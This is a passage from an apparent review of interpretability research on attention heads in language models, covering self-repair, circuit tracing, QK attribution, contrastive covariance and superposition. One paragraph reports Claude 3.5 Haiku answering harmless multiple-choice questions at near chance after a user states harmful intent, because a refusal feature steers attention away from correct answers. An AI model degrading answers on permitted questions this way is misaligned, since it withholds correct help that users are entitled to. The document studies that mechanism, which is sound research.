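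Wang and colleagues left open whether the position signal contains the place of the first "John" in the sentence, its distance from the second, or something else. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a different answer using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites internal vectors as sums of a few features. In the layers with induction heads, three features mattered for the model's answer, and all three depended on whether the repeated name had come before or after the word "and".

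The researchers tested this without the SAE. They patched in outputs from sentences with other names and with filler text that changed the position and distance, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". About 93% of the logit difference remained, relative to zero ablation. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained.

The features also changed the account of the S-inhibition heads. In our sentence, the repeated "John" follows "and", and the signal reduces attention to the name in that position. If the sentence began "When John and Mary", the signal would instead increase attention to the name after "and", which is the answer. "Inhibition" therefore describes only part of what these heads do. However, the SAEs reconstructed layers 0, 7 and 8 too poorly for the researchers to redo the whole circuit analysis using features.

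### When other heads make up for a loss

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They removed all three name movers at once and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads now supported the answer. Four closely resembled name movers, but others behaved differently, including two that copied both names equally.

This is called self-repair, although it need not be a mechanism that developed for that purpose. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as the difference between two changes:

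$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Ablation alone would make this head look less than half as important as its direct contribution suggests.

Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head at a time in several models, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text. They found self-repair in many heads in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Previous-token and induction heads did not seem to be affected.

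Part of the effect comes from LayerNorm. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so LayerNorm divides it by a smaller number, and everything else in it counts for more. If the correct token has a score of 15 and the divisor shrinks by 2%, its score rises by about 0.3 without any other head responding. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they consider the figure rough.

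Another part comes from components that had been offsetting the removed head's effect. Suppose a head raises the score of "Mary" by 1, and a later component lowers it by 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes that response, so the score falls by only 0.3. Negative name movers can produce this effect because they have less to suppress once the name movers are gone. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates these sources in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. Removing ten heads led to 0.97 logits of self-repair, of which 0.51 came from other heads and MLP layers, and the rest from weaker suppression and normalisation.

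### Do backup heads switch on?

The term "backup" suggests that a head is idle until another one fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later components never change their behavior. To test this, they varied the strength of an upstream signal instead of simply removing it. In their main experiments, four models judged whether statements were true or false. They fitted the contribution of each later component with a straight line:

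$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the unchanged model, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when the signal is reversed. If a component switches on after a failure, its contribution should stay flat at first and then rise. Of the 81 components tested, 68 instead had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the components counteracted the signal. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9% of the component's range.

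In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed this rule, and all seven counteracted the name signal. This is good evidence that much apparent repair is the removal of constant opposition. However, it doesn't cover the other three heads, and most of the evidence comes from individual directions in a different task. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the effect in the team's true-or-false experiments, but the 30% estimate comes from other models and ordinary text.

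### Remedies for self-repair

Rushing and Nanda recommend either holding the LayerNorm factor fixed or avoiding zero ablation, which disturbs the size of the residual stream most. They also suggest path patching because it limits which later components can respond. Comparing a head's direct contribution with the effect of ablating it at least reveals that self-repair has taken place.

To find the backups themselves, researchers can test the remaining heads again after removing the main ones. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, score each head by how much its importance grows:

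$$\text{growth} = \text{effect with main heads removed} - \text{effect in the intact model}$$

In this version of the task, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28, or about 11%. Removing the eight backups as well lowered it 1.9 times as much as expected from the heads' individual effects.

The growth score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. When Gong and colleagues first removed three other heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure dropped to 40%, so the score depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged. The method requires knowing the main heads in advance, and comparing only two conditions cannot show whether a backup switched on or had been counteracting the main heads all along.

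Even a corrected circuit describes only one task. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) examined the parameters of every head in GPT-2 small and found 21 name-copying heads besides the name movers. Wang and colleagues had identified only six of those 21. A head's role can also depend on which other heads are active. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam and colleagues (2025) trained an adjustable gate on every head in Llama 3 models and found several small sets of heads that could each do the same task.

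### Tracing a circuit from one forward pass

Patching takes many runs and requires a suitable second prompt. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, proposed tracing a circuit from a single ordinary run instead. This also avoids self-repair, because no component is removed. Their later method, attention-causal communication (ACC), looks for the smallest set of earlier contributions without which a head would not have attended where it did.

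Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, improved the method and called it ACC++. It works backward from heads that directly affect the answer:

1. Choose a head and two positions between which it attends strongly.
2. Divide the vectors at these positions into contributions from earlier components, along directions that the head's QK circuit responds to.
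3. Remove the most influential contributions one by one, recalculating the attention weight each time, until it falls below a threshold.
4. Repeat the procedure for the earlier heads that supplied those contributions.

For the name task in GPT-2 small, the average circuit had 154 connections, compared with 639 for Franco and Crovella's version. Each circuit belongs to one prompt, so differences between prompts are visible. GPT-2 small used clearly different circuits depending on which name came first. When the answer was the second name, four heads marked it as the "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 responded to that mark. When the answer was the first name, as in our sentence, the signals were more general. This fits the SAE finding about "and", but another language model wrote the signal descriptions, so they are only suggestive.

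Franco and colleagues checked ACC++ by removing some of the signals it identified from the running model. This often affected performance on the task, even though the residual stream barely changed (cosine similarity close to 0.99). The circuits it found also overlapped heavily with those found by patching. But the tracing itself shows only what caused a head's attention, not whether that attention changed the answer, and it doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal.

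*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) presents UNPACK, a method that assigns credit for the answer itself. It starts with each component's direct contribution. It divides a head's credit among the positions the head attended to, then among the earlier components that shaped its queries, keys and values. It treats MLP layers similarly and continues until all credit reaches the input tokens.

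In GPT-2 small, the best version of UNPACK gave "Mary" or its equivalent the most credit in 97% of 100 prompts, compared with 21% for a version that followed only the keys. UNPACK also recovered the main connections in Wang and colleagues' circuit. For each head, the expected type of earlier head was among the 100 strongest in at least 95% of traces. However, this check used the known circuit to decide whether to look at queries, keys or values, and UNPACK does not yet have a good way to make that choice for an unknown circuit.

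Chen, van Stein and Plaat also compared their scores with ablation in five Pythia models. They cut the connection from one component to all later attention layers, or to all later MLP layers, and measured how much the model's predictions on ordinary text worsened. Within a layer, the average rank correlation between the score and this worsening was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs. This supports the scores for single connections, but not the way UNPACK divides credit over many steps. That division depends on the rules chosen. Across six versions, the average share of credit for the correct name ranged from −0.1% to 39.9%.

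Contribution and causal effect can also differ even when every calculation is correct. A trace of the unchanged model can show that the name movers supplied most of the support for "Mary", but removing all three reduces the logit difference by only 5%. One cannot predict this small drop from the trace, because it depends on how the other heads respond to an input they never received in the original run.

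## How can one find out why a head attended to a token?

An attention map shows where a head attended, and the tracing methods in the last section show which earlier components led it there. Neither shows what the head matched. If a head attends from a second "Aunt" back to "Sally", its QK circuit might match any name, only the names of aunts and uncles, or whatever token last followed "Aunt".

There are two main ways to find out. QK attribution, which Kamath and colleagues applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku, splits the attention score for two tokens into contributions from pairs of features. Contrastive covariance, a method from Lee and colleagues, compares queries and keys across many prompts to find the directions that represent a property chosen in advance.

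### Splitting a score into pairs of features

QK attribution starts by writing the residual stream at position $i$ as SAE features, plus a constant bias $b$ and an error $\epsilon_i$ that the features fail to capture:

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(i)\, d_a + b + \epsilon_i$$

Here $d_a$ is the direction of feature $a$, and $f_a(i)$ is how active it is at position $i$. If we substitute this sum for both vectors in the formula for the attention score and multiply out the brackets, we get

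$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{a,c} f_a(i)\, f_c(j)\; d_a^T W_Q^T W_K\, d_c \;+\; \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

Each term in the sum combines one feature at the attending position with one at the attended position. It is large if both features are active and the QK circuit matches their directions. The terms add up exactly to the score, so a researcher can rank them by size and look at what the top pairs represent. Many models normalise the residual stream before a head uses it, and Kamath and colleagues replace that step with a linear approximation.

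As an example, take a prompt that mentions Aunt Mary Sue and ends with "Aunt Mary". Haiku completes it with "Sue", and Kamath and colleagues found two strong feature pairs behind the attention from the last "Mary" to "Sue". The features in this table are theirs, but the numbers are invented:

| Feature at "Mary" | Feature at "Sue" | Activations | Match | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | token after "Mary" | 2 × 1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
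| "Mary" | name of an aunt or uncle | 2 × 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| name of an aunt or uncle | token after "Mary" | 1 × 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| name of an aunt or uncle | name of an aunt or uncle | 1 × 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The four contributions total 5.3. If the bias and error terms add another 0.7, the score is 6.0. Most of the score comes from two pairs that work independently, and the mixed pairs contribute little, as in the real prompt. Kamath and colleagues also found that the query-side bias interacts with features for names in general. Since the bias is the same at every position, these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

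### A score is only half of the explanation

Suppose the same prompt also mentions Aunt Sally. "Sally" is the name of an aunt but did not follow "Mary", so its score is 0.4 + 2.0 + 0.7 = 3.1, if the bias and error terms are the same. That is 2.9 lower than the score for "Sue", so "Sue" gets about 18 times as much attention. The whole difference comes from the feature for the token after "Mary". The aunt-or-uncle pair is the second-largest part of the score for "Sue", but it doesn't explain why the head attended more to "Sue" than to "Sally", because it adds the same amount to both scores.

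QK attribution explains attention scores but not how they compete in the softmax. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position, including negative terms, but they still have to look for the important competitors by hand. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by giving A a higher score. Analyzing one pair of tokens at a time would miss this rule.

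Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, found such competition in GPT-2 small. One feature in a head's output activated when "com" followed "://", as at the end of a web address. If the address contained "twitter", that token drew attention away from "://" and suppressed the feature. Someone who examined only the score between "com" and "://" would miss this. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that contained a matching pair also contained a distractor. When the researchers inserted distracting words into texts that activated first-layer features, the activations fell, and they fell further as more copies were added.

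One remedy is to include the softmax in the analysis. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculated the scores between features from the model's parameters, without any text. In Llama 3.1-8B, the average scores were negative in almost every layer. This means little by itself, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the attention weights unchanged. They therefore applied a softmax to each query feature's scores, as if all the key features were tokens it could attend to.

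To test the results, Liu and Deng removed features from the model as it ran and measured how attention changed in the next layer. Removing a query feature with a few strongly preferred keys typically changed attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparable feature active at the same position. For key features that attracted several queries, the change was 9 to 37 times as large. The calculation therefore identifies features that direct attention, but it compares single features with each other, whereas a real token has many active at once.

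ACC++, the tracing method from the last section, already takes competition into account on a given prompt, because it measures effects on the attention weight, not just on the score. But many of the signals it finds are hard to put into words. Franco and colleagues tested whether the automatically generated description of each signal fitted its strongest examples better than random text. It did for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

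### Finding the heads worth explaining

Most heads have little effect on any particular answer, so a researcher also needs to know which ones to examine. Kamath and colleagues start from an attribution graph, which links the active features in a model according to how much each contributes to the next. Earlier attribution graphs treated the attention weights as fixed and added up the effects of all heads, so they could not show which heads carried a feature's effect from one position to another, or why those heads attended there.

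A head loading is the part of a link that passes through one head. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, it is

$$\text{loading} = f_s\, f_t\, (d_t^T W_O W_V\, d_s)\, \alpha_{ts}$$

where $\alpha_{ts}$ is the head's attention from the target's position to the source's. The loading is high if the head attends strongly to the source and its OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. Head loadings identify the heads that matter for a link, and QK attribution then explains their scores.

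If two features are many layers apart, information can travel between them along a huge number of routes through different heads. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE for the residual stream at every layer and linking only features in adjacent layers, so no route passes through more than one head. But this makes the contributions that pass through MLP layers nonlinear, and an attribution may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

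### Completing "Aunt Sally"

The first case study is about why Haiku repeats a name. The prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads that carried "Sally" to the end of the prompt used two kinds of match, one for names in general and one for the names of aunts and uncles.

Kamath and colleagues tested the second kind by changing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally". They changed these features only in the input to the QK circuits of the heads with high loadings, about 3% to 10% of all heads, so the heads could still copy "Sally" if they attended to it. With the features removed, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the features caused the attention and that the attention caused the answer. They had to change so many heads partly because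 of self-repair. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

The model also has to record at the first "Sally" that "Aunt" came before it. In a standard induction circuit, a previous-token head does this by matching positions. In Haiku, most of the attention score came from "first name" features at "Sally" and features for a title before a name, active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". Kamath and colleagues left position out of their analysis, but it probably matters, because in a text with several titles, "Sally" should attend to the nearest one.

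Position is hard to include when a model uses rotary embeddings. *AdaRoPE* (2026) gives the score in such models as

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\, q_i^T R_{j-i}\, k_j$$

where $R_{j-i}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. It turns the entries of the vectors in pairs, each at its own speed. In the usual setup, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per position. Two vectors that point the same way in this pair have a dot product of 1 at distance zero but cos 3 = −0.99 at a distance of three tokens. In a head with 128 entries, the slowest pair still gives 0.99 at a distance of 1,000. The same two features can therefore raise the score at one distance and lower it at another.

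So $W_Q^T W_K$ alone no longer determines the score. *SVD-Attention* (2026) still uses this matrix to analyse Llama-2-7B, but only as an approximation. Franco and colleagues first apply a suitable rotation to the residual stream vectors, which lets them keep a single matrix for each head, and they prove that this gives the correct score. Kamath and colleagues expect QK attribution to extend to rotary models, although the formula above is for attention without rotation.

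### A French antonym

Haiku completes a French prompt meaning "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand" ("large"). An earlier attribution graph had linked "small" features to "large" features. Kamath and colleagues suspected that some heads reverse the meaning of what they move, but could not confirm this or explain why such heads would be active on this prompt.

Head loadings showed that a limited set of heads links "small" to "large". Weakening the "opposite" features on the query side made the model much less likely to answer "grand", and it began to predict "petit" and similar words such as "faible" ("weak"). Weakening "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. The model therefore uses the prompt's request for an opposite to determine where these heads attend. Because the heads link "small" to "large", their OV circuits must also do at least part of the reversal.

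### Leaning toward the correct answer

The third prompt asks what year World War II ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as answers A, B and C. Haiku chooses B. In the heads responsible for this choice, a query feature for "about to answer a multiple-choice question" matched a key feature for "correct answer", and so did the query-side bias. These heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers whatever the prompt, and a multiple-choice question strengthens that tendency.

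To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on the tokens of answer B and, in some runs, strengthened them on those of A or C. They report that the results confirmed the mechanism, but they could not fully explain how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" feature seemed to combine information about 1945 with information from the question about the end of the war, but much of what came from other tokens was in the SAE's error terms, which have no labels.

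Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a case in which a second feature pair counteracts the first. Haiku answered all 129 questions in a two-option test correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when each question followed a statement that the user intended harm. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right answer than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases, but the heads that select an answer no longer reliably attended to the right one.

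QK attribution pointed to a query feature for refusing a request and offering an alternative. It interacted negatively with key features that detect harm, which lowered attention to the tokens where those features were active. In one of the heads, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. Weakening the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, even when the researchers weakened it only on the query side of some heads in the middle layers. But weakening the harm feature on the right answer did not reliably help. This may be because the features miss part of the mechanism, since error terms also interacted with the refusal feature.

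The LessWrong forum post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that this kind of account cannot be general. If the options come before the question, the causal mask prevents the model from marking an option as correct while it processes that option. Some Llama 3 models still answer well in either order. In three combinations of model and question type, each with at least 90% accuracy in both orders, the heads that contributed most to the answer were nearly the same between the two orders.

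The objection shows that models need another mechanism when the question comes last, but it does not refute the account of Haiku, where the question came first and the researchers changed the feature directly. The post lists heads by their direct contribution to the answer, and the same head could match a "correct answer" feature when the question comes first and something else when it comes last. Running QK attribution on both kinds of prompt would help settle whether this happens.

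### Checking whether a banana is yellow

In the last case study, the choice of head determines the answer. When asked a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is a given color, Haiku answers "Yes" if the color in the prompt is yellow and "No" if it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out that bananas are yellow and then compare this with the color in the prompt, but they found no clear evidence of that.

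Instead, they found two sets of heads that attend from the color back to "banana". Concordance heads attend when the two fit together, and discordance heads attend when they conflict:

| | "yellow" and "banana" | "red" and "banana" | Feature that the head writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance heads | Raises the score | Lowers the score | Plausible properties of things |
| Discordance heads | Lowers the score | Raises the score | Discordant statements |

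Later layers turn these features into "Yes" or "No". Similar features at "banana" contribute in both versions of the prompt, so a graph that adds up all the heads cannot show why the answers differ.

The researchers then took the prompt with "yellow" and changed only the query side of these heads, strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also reverse the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took a larger change than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a statement must pass several checks to count as true, while one conflict is enough for it to count as false.

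The same heads seem to check sums. The concordance heads attended more from "23" to "5" in "18+5=23" than from "23" to "6" in "18+6=23", and the discordance heads did the reverse. The query-side features represented numbers spaced five apart, so the model apparently recognised a pattern without first calculating the sum. Kamath and colleagues report attention patterns and attributions for the sums but no interventions, and they don't yet know how many kinds of statement these heads can check.

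### From one prompt to a general rule

An attribution explains one score in one prompt, and the explanation may not hold for other prompts. Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776. On individual examples, QK attribution paired a feature for "1" with one for the three digits that followed, which suggested that the head would do the same for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tested each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

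Contrastive covariance uses many prompts from the start. For each query, Lee and colleagues choose one key that matches it in some property, such as belonging to the category that the prompt asks about, and one that does not. Ideally, the two keys are alike in every other way. They multiply each query by each key as an outer product, $qk^T$, a table that contains every entry of the query times every entry of the key. Then they average the tables for each group and subtract:

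$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[qk^T \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[qk^T \mid \text{no match}]$$

For a simple invented case, suppose queries and keys have two entries. The first is 1 for animals and −1 for plants, and the second is 1 or −1 for some unrelated property. If the first entries match, their product is always 1, and if they do not match, it is always −1. Every other product is as often 1 as −1, so it averages zero in both groups:

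$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Only the entry for animals and plants remains. In a real head, a property rarely lines up with single entries, so Lee and colleagues apply a singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta C = U \Sigma V^T$$

This breaks the table into pairs of directions, each pair with its own strength. Each pair has one direction in the queries (a column of $U$) and one in the keys (a column of $V$). The rank is the number of pairs needed to account for 99% of the table's squared size, and it is an estimate of how many dimensions the head uses for the property.

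### Tests on a small head

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on a single trained head for which they knew the right answer. The head had to pick one of 16 items by matching two hidden properties, each with between 2 and 12 dimensions. The head's queries and keys had 8 or 16 entries.

When the two properties together needed fewer dimensions than the head had, the method recovered the correct rank for each. The researchers then swapped the parts of two keys that encoded both properties, and all the attention moved from the correct item to the other one. Swapping random directions moved much less attention.

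When the properties needed more dimensions than the head had, the head represented both in overlapping directions, and the estimated ranks were wrong. Nobody knows in advance how many properties a head in a large model has to represent, so a low rank could reflect the same overlap.

### Categories and boxes in larger models

In Llama 3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues examined the three strongest filter heads, which attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) took up a single dimension, and the query for each category lined up with the keys of its items. When the researchers swapped these five dimensions between the key of an item in the requested category and the key of another item, attention shifted toward the other item. The shift was much larger than when they swapped five random dimensions, but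 it was incomplete, so the heads must also match on something else.

Lee and colleagues also studied binding, using prompts that place nine objects in lettered boxes and ask which box holds one of them. In nine heads that often attended to the right box, they looked for the object's place in the list, which usually took up two or three dimensions, and its identity, which usually took up nine or ten. Swapping either property between the keys of two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. They repeated the category and binding interventions in Qwen 3-4B.

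Researchers can also use these directions to split a single attention score into parts. The query is the sum of a part for place, a part for identity and a remainder, and each part's dot product with a key is its share of the score. In one example, the identity part contributed more than the place part, though it also had more dimensions. The place part wrongly favored box B, and the identity part wrongly favored box A. These mistakes may not be visible after the softmax. The remainder's share is the portion of the score that the two properties don't explain. If the directions for place and identity overlap, the shares depend on which part the researcher separates first.

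Unlike QK attribution, contrastive covariance needs no SAE, but it finds only the properties a researcher thinks to test, which may not be the units the model uses. In the small head, Lee and colleagues defined each property as one block of several dimensions, but when there was enough room, the head represented the dimensions as separate features. The method recovered the block but did not show that the head had divided it.

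## Is a single head the right unit to interpret?

A name such as "answer-selection head" implies that the head has one function and that no other head shares it. Most studies so far started with a task and looked for the heads that matter for it, which tests neither assumption. The same heads may do other things on other text, and the function may be spread across heads that each contribute too little to stand out.

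To see what heads do outside a chosen task, Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, an interactive tool that shows a head's attention across a large sample of ordinary text. A user browses the passages where the head attends most strongly, then breaks down individual attention scores with QK attribution. The researchers describe four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, ranging from well to only partly understood.

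### A head that matches rhymes

The head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" is the easiest of the four to explain. In the same passage, it also performs ordinary induction, attending from "I'm" to the token after an earlier "I'm". Both behaviors can be described as copying what followed something similar in sound or wording.

Luger and colleagues found related heads that match words across languages, match "aunt" with "uncle", or match the first item of one list with the first item of another. The usual induction scores count only exact repetitions, so they miss this behavior.

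### Three unrelated jobs in one head

Earlier research had identified an early-layer head that helps Haiku keep track of line width. It attends from one line break to the previous one and, with help from heads that count characters, computes the line's length. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues saw the same head link the parts of long words, such as "ability" to "interpret". It also links the parts of years from 1000 to 1986, such as "776" to "1" in "1776", as the last section described.

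To check whether the head separates these cases, they collected its queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where its output was largest. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In all three sets, the vectors for different jobs formed separate clusters. This is good evidence that the head is polysemantic, meaning it does several unrelated jobs, but it isn't conclusive because the directions with the most variation need not be the ones that affect attention. A stronger test would be to build three heads that each do one job and check whether together they reproduce the original.

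### Answer selection as part of a broader job

Luger and colleagues also examined one of the heads that select answers to multiple-choice questions. None of the passages where the head was most active contained such a question. Principal component analysis gave one continuous cloud instead of clusters, so they could not tell from it whether the head had one function or several.

QK attribution was more informative. In multiple-choice questions, sentiment labelling and dialogue between two speakers, the head's queries at positions where the model was about to produce something matched keys at earlier content that the model had marked as relevant. The head's OV circuit then copied that content. The head therefore seems to help the model repeat earlier parts of a text by identifying which one comes next.

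However, different features are active in each case, so this could be one broad job or many that look alike. The researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that came out pointing in a similar direction. They found more features for relevant content. These were nearly perpendicular to one another in the residual stream, so their similarity comes from the head's own weights. When they did the same for the years job of the line-width head, they found only features about years.

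Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single broad job. They are unsure because they studied only a few examples and have no description of that job precise enough to test on new text.

### The city that does not belong

The fourth head mostly attends between places, and sometimes between people and sports teams. In one passage it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", although Kidd is better known for playing for the Nets. This suggested that the head avoids attending between things that belong together.

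To test this, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and say that all are in a certain country, when one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

The head does this through its query and key matrices, which reverse the relation between countries and their own cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for those that point in opposite directions. After the researchers subtracted the averages, a country's query had a similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a similarity of 0.17.

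Despite finding a clear rule, a 98% success rate and a mechanism in the weights, the researchers concluded that they had found only part of what the head does, even with places. When they went back to ordinary text, some of the head's examples did not involve places at all, and others linked places in the same region with no odd one out.

### What a narrow test leaves out

Luger and colleagues conclude from these cases and earlier work that a head's behavior on ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. For example, testing a head only on sentences about cities can show what it does with cities, but not what else it does.

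Ablation has the same limit. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removing a polysemantic head disrupts all its functions at once, so the result shows that the head matters but not what it does. Removing Haiku's line-width head, for example, might cause errors in years and long words as well as in line lengths. A researcher who tested only line lengths would miss the other errors and might conclude that the head had no other function.

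### Behaviors spread over several heads

A job can also be spread over several heads so that no single head shows it whole, which researchers call attention superposition. As an invented example, take "keys to cabinet" and two heads at "cabinet" that both move information about whether a word is singular or plural. Head B writes this information with the opposite sign, so we subtract its weights:

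| | "keys" | "to" | "cabinet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of head A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weights of head B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A minus B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The contributions from "cabinet" cancel, and "to" is neither singular nor plural, so together the heads move only the information that "keys" is plural. However, "cabinet" looks important in both attention maps.

A head can be polysemantic without superposition. Luger and colleagues explain this by comparing heads with neurons in an MLP layer. A neuron writes in a single direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. A head can write in many directions, so it could put information about years in one and line width in another, and later layers could read either from that head alone.

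Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, looked for superposition in an 18-layer language model using multi-token transcoders. These are auxiliary networks that learn to reproduce an attention layer's output using only a few features at a time. Each feature detects something at earlier positions, moves it and writes a result at a later position. Its attention pattern is a mixture of the patterns of the layer's heads:

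$$P_f = \sum_h w_{f,h}\, A_h$$

Here $A_h$ is the attention pattern of head $h$, and $w_{f,h}$ is a learned number, possibly negative, that sets how much feature $f$ uses that head.

For comparison, they trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. To reach the same error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also linked apparently unrelated tokens more often.

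A network that can mix heads should do at least as well as one that cannot, so the evidence for behaviors spread across heads is the size of the gap. Some of this gap may instead come from heads that duplicate each other. If three induction heads do much the same thing, one mixed feature can cover all three, while a network that cannot mix heads may need a feature for each.

Jermyn and colleagues found signs of sharing between layers too. They trained one SAE on the value vectors of layer 4, one on those of layer 10, and one on both together. The two-layer SAE needed about half as many active features as the two single-layer SAEs combined to reach the same error. They chose these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, so other pairs of layers may have less in common. The residual stream also carries much of the same information through both layers, which could produce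 shared features even if the heads use that information differently.

Jermyn and colleagues considered these results significant evidence of attention superposition, but they ask readers to treat them all as preliminary. Luger and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later wrote that they suspected attention superposition existed but had no confirmed example in a real language model. They would like to see a behavior that makes little sense in any one head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together.

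### Evidence from other ways of dividing attention

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 small units, each of which writes in only one direction. Of these units, 64 are active at a time. About 25% of the units corresponded to several original heads. For example, one unit performs induction only for the word "you", and its work was split almost equally between two of the model's induction heads. Both heads already perform induction, so this example shows that heads can share a job, but not that the job is undetectable when each head is studied alone.

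*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) provides better causal evidence. It splits the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into simple parts that each read one direction and write one direction. The method looks for a set of parts where only a few are needed on any given input, so that removing any combination of the others barely changes the output.

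Every query and key part that Bushnaq and colleagues examined in the second layer spanned more than one head. One query part and one key part, both active on over 96% of tokens, seemed to produce attention to recent tokens in several heads. When they removed that query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query part had no distinguishable effect on average. Even the clearest previous-token head placed only about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and it also attended to punctuation and line breaks.

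The heads that shared this attention behavior seemed to read mostly different information from the tokens they attended to, so sharing it may let the layer move more information than one head could. Bushnaq and colleagues call the behavior distributed, and reserve "superposition" for layers that spread a set of computations over a smaller number of heads. Their result shows that one behavior can span multiple heads in a small model, but not that the layer has to fit many behaviors into too few heads.

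### Smaller shares in larger models

In *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026), the importance of individual heads varied with model size. Armstrong asked 22 models a yes-or-no question such as "Is chess a sport?", inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's own answer, and then asked a second question about the same topic. The inserted answer often changed how likely the model was to answer "Yes" to the second question.

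To find the heads responsible, he ranked them on half of the subjects and tested the top ten on the other half. He copied their outputs from the run with "Yes" into the run with "No", at every position after the answer. Reproducing the whole difference between the runs counted as 100% of the effect.

| Models | Share of the effect carried by ten heads |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters | 106–144% |
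| Instruction-tuned, 1.7 to 4 billion | 61–124% |
| Instruction-tuned, 7 to 9 billion | 41–79% |
| Instruction-tuned, 14 to 33 billion | 41–61% |
| Instruction-tuned, 70 to 73 billion | 28–40% |
| Base models, 4 to 8 billion | 106–134% |

Instruction-tuned models are base models trained further to follow instructions. A share above 100% means that other heads have the opposite effect. Ten random heads accounted for at most 10%.

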